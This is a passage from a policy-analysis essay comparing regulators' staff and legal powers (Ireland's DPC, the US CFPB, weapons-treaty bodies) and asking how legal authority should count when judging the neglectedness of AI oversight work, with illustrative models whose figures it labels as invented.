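Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) gained comparable powers in May 2018, when the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, took effect. It could fine a company up to 4% of worldwide turnover or €20 million, whichever was higher, and order it to stop using people's data. Google, Meta, Apple, TikTok and many others had their European headquarters in Ireland, so the DPC, which had employed fewer than 30 people in 2014, became their lead supervisor for the whole EU.

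| Year | Staff at year-end | Budget | Fines announced against large technology companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 110 | €11.7m | None |
| 2020 | About 145 | €16.9m | €0.45m |
| 2022 | About 195 | €23.2m | €687m |
| 2024 | About 250 | €28m | €652m |

The DPC took more than two and a half years to impose its first GDPR fine on a large technology company, €450,000 against Twitter in December 2020. Meanwhile, it had to handle complaints from the public, which rose by 75% to 7,215 in 2019. It had 70 formal inquiries open at the end of that year and 83 a year later. In 2021 the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a campaign group, calculated that 98% of the major cross-border cases referred to Ireland remained unresolved, a figure the DPC disputed. That year the European Parliament asked the Commission to take legal action against Ireland for failing to enforce the GDPR.

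The large fines came later and peaked in 2023 at about €1.9 billion, including the €1.2 billion fine against Meta. By mid-2025 the total was about €4 billion. The DPC roughly doubled its staff before issuing these large fines, but this is weaker evidence for headcount than it seems, because the fines of 2022 and 2023 came from inquiries that had started years earlier. The DPC would have finished some of those inquiries without hiring anyone.

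Other countries' regulators also made the fines much larger. Under the GDPR, they can object to the DPC's draft decisions in cross-border cases, and a board of all the national authorities settles the dispute. When the DPC proposed to fine Meta at most €59 million over advertising on Facebook and Instagram, the board told it to raise the amount, and the final fines came to €390 million. The DPC had not wanted to impose the €1.2 billion fine at all. The regulators disagreed about how severe to be, so more investigators in Dublin would not have led the DPC to propose the larger fines. The AI Office has sole authority over general-purpose models, so it can avoid these lengthy disputes, but no board of other regulators can overrule it if it is too lenient.

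A company does not have to pay an Irish fine until a court confirms it, and most of the companies fined have appealed, so by 2025 the DPC had collected only about €20 million of the €4 billion in fines. It therefore needs lawyers for years after each decision, and a small regulator that takes on several large companies at once may spend much of its time defending old cases.

The DPC got much faster results when a company needed its cooperation to launch a product. In June 2023, it said Google had not given it enough information about the privacy risks of its chatbot Bard, and Google postponed the EU launch by about a month. In August 2024, the DPC asked Ireland's High Court for an urgent order to stop X from using Europeans' posts to train its chatbot Grok. Within days, before the court had ruled, X agreed to suspend the practice. By contrast, the privacy group noyb filed complaints about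 Facebook and Instagram on the day the GDPR took effect and waited more than four and a half years for a decision.

These quick cases are not a fair sample, because a delay of a few weeks costs a company much less than a €1 billion fine, and X may have wanted to avoid a public hearing. Still, they suggest that threatening to delay a product can achieve more per official than a long inquiry. The AI Office's nearest equivalent is its power to restrict or withdraw a model.

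### An American bureau that kept its powers but stopped most of its work

The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) supervises banks and other lenders. Congress created it after the 2008 financial crisis and gave it the power to examine companies, compel documents, write rules and seek penalties. At the start of 2025 it had about 1,700 employees. In February the Trump administration's acting director, Russell Vought, closed its headquarters and told staff to stop nearly all their work.

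In April the bureau tried to dismiss almost 1,500 people and keep about 200. Employees' unions and consumer groups sued, and court orders blocked most of the dismissals. In July Congress left the bureau's main powers in place but cut its funding cap by nearly half. Later that year the administration argued that the bureau could not lawfully draw its usual money from the Federal Reserve. A judge rejected the argument, and in January 2026 Vought requested $145 million to keep the bureau running.

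Examinations stopped first. Before February 2025, examiners regularly visited lenders to look at their records. In an internal memo in April, the bureau planned to halve the number of examinations once they resumed and to concentrate on the largest banks. In November it announced that examiners would begin each new examination by reading the company a pledge of humility.

The bureau also dropped about 20 lawsuits, including one against Capital One for allegedly cheating savers out of more than $2 billion in interest. It released some companies from settlements they had already signed, one of which required Navy Federal Credit Union to refund $80 million to customers.

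The rules and systems that needed little effort from officials lasted better. Lenders still had to give borrowers the legally required disclosures and report data on their mortgage lending. The public could still file complaints through the bureau's website, which forwards them to companies for a reply. The complaint system had handled more than 3 million complaints in 2024. None of this shows how carefully companies behaved when they knew an examination was unlikely, and the bureau was no longer collecting much evidence about that.

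State governments took over some of the enforcement. New York's attorney general sued Capital One in May 2025, less than three months after the bureau dropped its case, and later revived another case the bureau had dropped, over fraud on the payment network Zelle. State officials can enforce much of federal consumer finance law. A statute can therefore keep some of its effect when its main regulator stops work, if another body has the legal right and the staff to enforce it. The AI Act does not give national authorities the right to enforce its rules on general-purpose models.

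The CFPB is a poor test of what a regulator can do with few staff, because in 2025 most of its employees were still on the payroll but its leaders had told them not to work. An outsider who relied on its headcount or its statute that spring would have misjudged its capacity. Counting the examinations it began or the lawsuits it filed would have shown the change at once. Formal powers and staff both need leaders who are willing to use them, and neither headcount nor legal authority measures that willingness.

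### Which powers need many people

The three cases suggest that the number of staff a regulator needs to use a power depends largely on who has to do the work. Under a reporting duty, the company investigates its own incident and writes it up, whereas an evaluation requires the regulator to do most of the work, including building the tests, running them and defending its interpretation of the results.

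| Power or duty | Officials needed | What can go wrong with very few |
|---|---|---|
| Duty to report incidents | Few | Companies leave out incidents, and nobody notices |
| Information requests | Few to send, more to read the answers | Officials miss a false or evasive answer |
| Threat to restrict or delay a product | Few, if the company believes the threat | The company calls the bluff |
| Fines | Many for a contested case | Inquiries and appeals take years |
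| Inspections and model evaluations | Many, with specialist skills | Most sites or models go unexamined |

A small regulator can do more with its staff by using its least labor-intensive powers widely and the others selectively. The AI Office could, for example, put the same questions to every developer and then evaluate only the two or three models whose answers were least convincing. The paper mills that reported their own pollution faced a similar arrangement, except that inspectors visited every large mill at least once a year. AI companies know that the Office has not yet announced any compulsory evaluations, and until it does, a company that gives an incomplete answer has little reason to expect the Office to find out by testing the model.

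The Office could also hire outside experts under Article 92, which would let a small permanent staff supervise a larger number of evaluators. It may have difficulty finding people with the right skills who do not also work for the companies, because OpenAI and Anthropic already give several of the best-known evaluators access to their models on agreed terms.

Threatening to exclude a model from the EU market takes little staff time, but carrying out the threat takes much more. ABC News reports that the EU can cut off a company's access to the market, and a company with many European customers would probably do a lot to avoid that. But the European Commission would have to show that the model posed a serious risk, and the company could challenge the evidence in court. If the Commission opens investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, its few dozen evaluators may have to prepare evidence against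 both at once, while the companies' new models wait for testing.

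## How legal authority changes a judgment of neglectedness

A donor who cares about AI oversight could pay for tests that the EU AI Office's few dozen evaluators have no time to run, or for lawyers to draft a bill giving UK AISI legal powers. Many donors and people choosing careers compare such options by how much good one more unit of effort would do. That depends partly on neglectedness, which they usually judge by counting staff and money. This count leaves out legal authority, which can change which option looks best.

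### The formula and its scores

The usual formula comes from *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* by 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives career advice. 80,000 Hours developed the formula from an earlier version by Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder. It splits the good done by one extra person or dollar into three factors.

| Factor | What it measures | As a ratio |
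|---|---|---|
| Scale, or importance | How much better the world would be without the problem | Good done ÷ share of the problem solved |
| Solvability, or tractability | How much of the problem people would solve if they doubled the resources | Share solved ÷ percentage increase in resources |
| Neglectedness | How few resources are going in already | Percentage increase in resources ÷ extra person or dollar |

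Multiplying the ratios for importance, tractability and neglectedness gives the good done per extra person or dollar. One more person increases the resources of a ten-person field by 10%, but those of a thousand-person field by only 0.1%. If the problems the two fields work on are equally important and tractable, that person does 100 times as much good in the smaller field.

This relies on diminishing returns. People tend to take the best opportunities first, so later recruits get worse ones. In *Areas of endeavour*, Cotton-Barratt gives a reason to expect each doubling of effort to achieve about the same amount. Suppose a field contains ten problems that each take one person-year to solve, ten that each take 10, and ten that each take 100, and that the hard problems are no more valuable than the easy ones. The three batches take 10, 100 and 1,000 person-years, but solving each does about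 the same good. Total benefit then grows with the natural logarithm of the number of workers, ln(N), and an extra worker adds about 1/N.

The pattern does not depend much on how well people choose their problems. Cotton-Barratt modelled a field of 100 problems, each 5% harder than the one before. Under the logarithmic rule, a unit of effort should achieve a fifth as much after 1,000 units as after 200. When workers in the model spread their effort evenly over every unsolved problem, a unit of effort achieved about a quarter as much.

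Cotton-Barratt thinks the rule could apply to lobbying for a range of related policy changes. But it excludes fields in which one success is far bigger than the next, and it can fail near the start of a field. It may not fit AI oversight for both reasons, since the field is young and one statute could matter more than years of smaller gains. 80,000 Hours' *How to choose which world problem to focus on* adds that returns can increase when fewer than 100 people work on an issue. The 37th evaluator in Brussels might therefore add more than the 36th, for example by bringing a skill the unit lacks.

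80,000 Hours scores each factor on a scale where two points represent a tenfold difference. A problem scores 6 for neglectedness if it gets about $100 million a year or 1,000 full-time staff, 8 if it gets $10 million or 100 staff, and 10 if it gets $1 million or 10 staff. If money and staff give different scores, the analyst uses the lower one. The scores are for whole problems, such as malaria, and 80,000 Hours warns that a narrowly defined problem can look misleadingly good beside a broad one. Still, an analyst could compare two equally narrow problems, such as government testing of AI models in Britain and in the United States.

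On 80,000 Hours' neglectedness scale, British testing would score about 6, because UK AISI's £66 million a year is nearly $90 million. American testing would score 8, which makes it look almost ten times as neglected. The British score would still be 6 if Parliament gave UK AISI all five legal powers. 80,000 Hours also counts a problem's active supporters, so a large campaign for an AI law could make the problem look less neglected, even though passing the law would not.

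### A treaty with a smaller budget than a restaurant

Wiblin, Koehler and Harris (2020) wrote in *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity’s potential futures* that the Biological Weapons Convention, the treaty that has banned such weapons since 1975, has "just four employees, and a smaller budget than an average McDonald's". This well-known comparison comes from *The Precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord's book about threats to humanity's survival. The employees work in a support unit in Geneva that organises meetings and helps member states carry out the treaty. The convention's budget was still only about $2 million a year in 2025, based on figures from CBW Events, which reports on its meetings.

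The treaty against chemical weapons has a much larger organisation, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). Its 2026 budget is €82.9 million, more than 40 times as much, including €33.2 million for verification (OPCW, 2025). It approved 210 inspections of industrial sites for 2026 and 241 for 2027. The treaty also provides for challenge inspections, which let a member that suspects another of cheating have inspectors sent to a site there.

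Ord's comparison is good evidence that governments give the biological treaty a low priority, but weaker evidence that the treaty mainly lacks money. If donors raised the Geneva unit's budget to the OPCW's level, it could hire biologists and train officials, but none of them could enter a laboratory without an invitation. The OPCW spends more partly because its treaty gives its staff the expensive job of verification. Even without its verification budget, though, the OPCW would have nearly €50 million, more than 25 times what the biological treaty gets. Some of that money pays for offices and managers that support the inspectors, but governments also seem more willing to pay for work on chemical weapons.

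The $2 million also leaves out a lot of effort. According to UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, the unit sought outside money to help African countries carry out the treaty. Governments spend far more on their own disease surveillance and defences against biological attack. 80,000 Hours uses the term "indirect effort" for work that helps with a problem unintentionally or from an adjacent field, and usually leaves such work out of neglectedness. It adjusts for this work under solvability instead, because doubling the direct effort solves less of a problem if other people have already tried the promising approaches.

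It is hard to tell from the treaties' records how much the biological treaty's lack of a right to inspect matters. The Soviet Union joined that treaty at the start and secretly ran an enormous weapons programme for years afterwards, which inspectors might have exposed. But CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) credits the treaty with a major part in keeping biological weapons from spreading as widely as many people feared, despite its lack of verification. Syria joined the chemical treaty in 2013, and OPCW investigators later found that the Syrian air force had kept using chemical weapons, even though the OPCW had both money and the right to inspect.

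### Counting only the staff who hold powers

The simplest way to account for authority in a headcount is to leave out everyone who lacks it. UK AISI and CAISSI would then contribute nobody, and the evaluation unit in Brussels would contribute 36 people. More money for UK AISI would not make AI oversight look less neglected, which seems right to anyone who thinks oversight means being able to make a company do something. The method is also easy to check, because each body's powers are written in law.

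But it leaves out useful work, such as the American testers' discovery of the flaws in ChatGPT Agent that OpenAI fixed within a day. It also makes bodies with only some powers hard to count. Investigators at the NTSB, the American transport safety board, can subpoena a company but cannot fine it, so the board could add hundreds of people to the count or none, depending on which powers the analyst requires.

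The formula also fails when the count is zero, because adding one person to zero is an infinite percentage increase. 80,000 Hours avoids this by generally assuming that at least $1 million is going into any problem, however obscure. Another tester at UK AISI would not raise the count, because the same rule would exclude them, though a donor could easily misread the zero as a sign that the hire would do enormous good. Only a new law, or more staff at a body that already has legal powers, would raise the count.

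### Weighting staff by their powers

A less drastic method is to weight each person by what the law lets them do. If a tester without powers counts as 0.2 of an evaluator with powers, UK AISI's 100 testers count as 20 people, fewer than the 36 in Brussels. This gives the institutes some credit and fits the evidence from workplace inspections, which seem to achieve more when penalties are high.

One objection is that nobody knows the right fraction. It probably varies with the task, since companies agree to cheap fixes more readily than to delayed launches.

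A fractional weight for legal authority can also cancel out. If UK AISI's 100 testers count as 20, a new tester counts as 0.2, which is still a 1% increase. 80,000 Hours accepts weighted measures of effort but says they should lead to roughly the same answer if the analyst applies them consistently to neglectedness and solvability. For legal powers to affect the value of an extra worker, the analyst has to apply the weight to what staff achieve rather than to their number.

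The weight also affects the comparison if the analyst treats both bodies as part of one worldwide effort, which may be realistic because they test models from the same few companies. The effort then amounts to 56 people (20 + 36). A new evaluator in Brussels adds 1 and a new tester in London adds 0.2, so the evaluator is worth five times as much.

### Treating authority as a separate input

A donor could instead assess staff and money separately from legal powers, and ask which is scarcer. Stein and colleagues similarly distinguish access to information from staff and expertise.

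*An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026) also separates legal authority from resources, at least partly. It compares countries' AI policies using 25 criteria in five categories, scored from 1 (absent) to 5 (comprehensive). Enforceability covers a rule's legal status, how officials would detect violations and what sanctions they could impose. Resources are a separate criterion. Prabhakar and colleagues write that analysts must assess legal force separately from resources, because a strict law may have no staff to enforce it and a well-funded programme may not be legally binding. However, their criterion for institutional capacity combines a body's authority with its staff, expertise and funding.

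The separation between enforceability and resources largely disappears in the total score. By default, each category counts for a fifth of the total, and enforceability is one of six criteria in its category, so it counts for a thirtieth. A country that went from no enforceability to the highest score would raise its total by only 0.13 on the five-point scale. Raising the resources criterion from lowest to highest would have the same effect. Prabhakar and colleagues recognize that a high total can hide a weakness, and they want analysts to publish results by category as well. But enforceability and resources are in the same category, so a donor would need the scores for individual criteria to tell them apart.

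Keeping separate accounts of staff and legal powers shows what is missing. Britain has over 100 staff but no powers over developers of advanced models, which points a donor towards legislation. However, legal authority has no natural unit. A donor can compare $10 million with $100 million, but cannot say that a power to fine is three times a power to inspect. Separate accounts also do not give a single figure to compare with malaria or nuclear war, which is what many donors want from the formula. To get one, they would have to decide how to combine staff and powers.

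### Whether authority belongs under tractability

Someone who uses the formula as 80,000 Hours intends could say that legal authority need not affect the neglectedness score. By definition, the three factors multiply to give the good done per extra person, so nothing can be missing from them. If a lack of powers makes testers less effective, doubling the number of testers solves less of the problem, so the analyst should lower the tractability score. 80,000 Hours does consider legislation under tractability, which it calls solvability, and gives getting a new policy passed as an example of a small but realistic chance of a massive impact. It also calls resources the "most objective measure" of neglectedness, and mixing in a judgment about legal powers would make that measure less objective.

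This objection is correct about the arithmetic. An analyst who scored tractability carefully would not need to adjust neglectedness, and adjusting both would count the same weakness twice.

Treating legal authority as part of tractability is less convincing as advice, because people often quote neglectedness without a tractability score, as Ord does in his comparison. Tractability also measures only the effect of doubling the present kind of effort. If testers are ineffective because they lack legal powers, the low tractability score is a reason not to fund testers, but it may also be a reason to fund work on a statute. A single score for "AI oversight" cannot express both. The analyst could solve this by scoring two problems separately for scale, tractability and neglectedness: testing models under present law, and giving testers legal powers. The neglectedness of the second would depend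 on how many people draft and promote AI laws, which could be many or few whatever UK AISI's headcount.

### An illustrative calculation

The headcounts in this example are close to those of UK AISI and the Brussels unit, but the other figures are invented. Suppose a body's output is a × ln(N), where N is its number of staff and a is a weight from 0 to 1 for its authority. Body A has 100 staff and a weight of 0.2, because it depends on voluntary access. Body B has 36 staff and a weight of 1, because it has full powers.

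An extra worker adds about a/N, which is 0.2/100, or 0.002, at A and 1/36, or 0.028, at B. The worker therefore adds about 14 times as much at B. If the analyst ignored authority and set a to 1 for both bodies, the ratio would be only 2.8.

| Change at body A | Gain in output |
|---|---|
| Double the staff to 200 | 0.14 |
| Grant full powers | 3.7 |
| Do both | 4.4 |

Granting full powers adds about 27 times as much as doubling the staff. Staff and powers are also complements in this model, so new powers add more when there are more people to use them. If A had 20 staff rather than 100, full powers would add only 2.4. On these assumptions, an institute that already has a large staff is the best place to add legal powers, although its headcount makes it look the least neglected.

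The choice of 0.2 matters a great deal, as the next table shows.

| Weight for A | Value of an extra worker at B compared with A | Gain from doubling A's staff | Gain from giving A full powers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 56 times | 0.03 | 4.4 |
| 0.2 | 14 times | 0.14 | 3.7 |
| 0.5 | 5.6 times | 0.35 | 2.3 |
| 0.9 | 3.1 times | 0.62 | 0.46 |
| 1 | 2.8 times | 0.69 | 0 |

New powers are the better choice while the weight is below about 0.87. Above that, doubling the staff adds more. The weight also determines which body has more capacity now, since A's total output is higher than B's only if A's weight is above 0.78.

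The weight is the share of an empowered body's results that a body with the same staff but no legal powers could achieve, so it depends mainly on how often companies cooperate. In an earlier invented example, an institute removed 18% of dangers without legal powers and 54% with them, which would make the weight one-third. If companies already fixed 90% of confirmed faults voluntarily, the weight would be about 0.9. UK AISI's record of many repairs but no known postponed launch does not settle which weight is closer to the real one.

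The formula itself also favours legal powers, because it multiplies the slowly growing logarithm of headcount by a weight that can jump from 0.2 to 1 in a single vote. To match the gain from full powers by hiring alone, A would need 100 to the power of 5, or 10 billion, staff, more than the world's population. No real institute has such poor returns from hiring. The model is useful for showing which assumptions the answer depends on, but the 27-fold advantage is not an estimate of any real advantage.

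### Laws that pass or fail as a whole

A donor can fund testers one at a time, but a bill that would give A full powers either passes, adding 3.7, or fails, adding roughly nothing. 80,000 Hours uses expected value in such cases, so a 10% chance of solving a whole problem scores the same as certainly solving a tenth of it. By this method, a 4% chance of winning full powers would be worth slightly more than certainly doubling A's staff.

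The donation's value depends on how much it changes that chance. If a bill has a 30% chance of passing anyway and a campaign raises it to 32%, the campaign is worth 2% of 3.7, or about 0.07. If Parliament would otherwise have passed the same bill three years later, the campaign has gained only three years of the new powers.

In *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty*, Cotton-Barratt models a problem that people solve completely only once they have spent a certain amount on it, which nobody knows in advance. Suppose that getting a law passed will take between £1 million and £1 billion of campaigning, that each tenfold range is equally likely, and that campaigners have already spent £10 million without success. The amount needed must then be between £10 million and £1 billion. Another £1 million would have about a 2% chance of being enough, and would be worth about 0.08 in the model.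 If A cost £66 million a year, spending the same £1 million on staff there would add 0.003.

That is a 25-fold advantage for the campaign, but it depends heavily on the range of costs. If there were also an even chance that no amount of campaigning could succeed, perhaps because ministers had ruled the law out, the advantage would halve. 80,000 Hours lists political advocacy among the areas where cost-effectiveness is extremely hard to estimate, because the circumstances keep changing. It also treats a gap of three points or less between two problems as a close call. A 25-fold advantage is 2.8 points on its scale and the 14-fold advantage of working at B is 2.3, so by that standard neither should settle a decision.

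The biological weapons talks show how little partial success can be worth. Negotiators spent years on a legally binding agreement to strengthen the convention, including its verification, until the talks halted in 2001. Member states began a new process after 2022, and its last scheduled session is due to open on 7 December 2026. By the end of August, delegates had agreed, at least informally, on 93.5% of the text of a final report, according to CBW Events. But the group works by consensus, and if the whole report fails, no country has to stand by the paragraphs it has accepted. The Italian ambassador, Leonardo Bencini, warned that without an agreement the process "risks imploding" and years of work might be in vain.

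Even if delegates in Geneva agreed on the draft, no one would gain the right to inspect a laboratory. The draft would set up another group to discuss verification, and in August delegates still disagreed about whether the group's results could be legally binding. The support unit estimated that 20 days of such talks a year would cost about $600,000, nearly a third of the convention's budget. A donor could easily cover that cost without knowing whether the talks would ever lead to an inspection.

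### Powers that governments repeal or do not use

The calculation also assumes that A would keep its new powers. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 required developers of the most powerful models to tell the US government about their safety tests. President Trump revoked it in January 2025. A statute is harder to undo, but legislators can still weaken or delay it. Prabhakar and colleagues note that the EU has already revised the timetable for several of the AI Act's duties on high-risk systems.

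Neither legal authority nor staff is permanent, and a government can often cut a budget more easily than repeal a law. In 2025, for example, Congress cut the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's funding but not its main powers. A donor should therefore discount gains in both authority and staff for the chance that they will not last, and might discount an executive order more heavily than a statute or a budget.

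A body may also keep a power for decades without using it. No country requested a challenge inspection in the chemical weapons treaty's first 25 years. Some governments may have behaved better because a rival could have requested one, but we cannot tell how many from the treaty's text. Similarly, the EU AI Office has so far used only its power to demand information. Body B's weight of 1 is based on what the law allows, so it may overstate the value of B's powers. If they were worth half as much in practice as on paper, an extra worker at B would be worth about 7 times as much as one at A, rather than 14.
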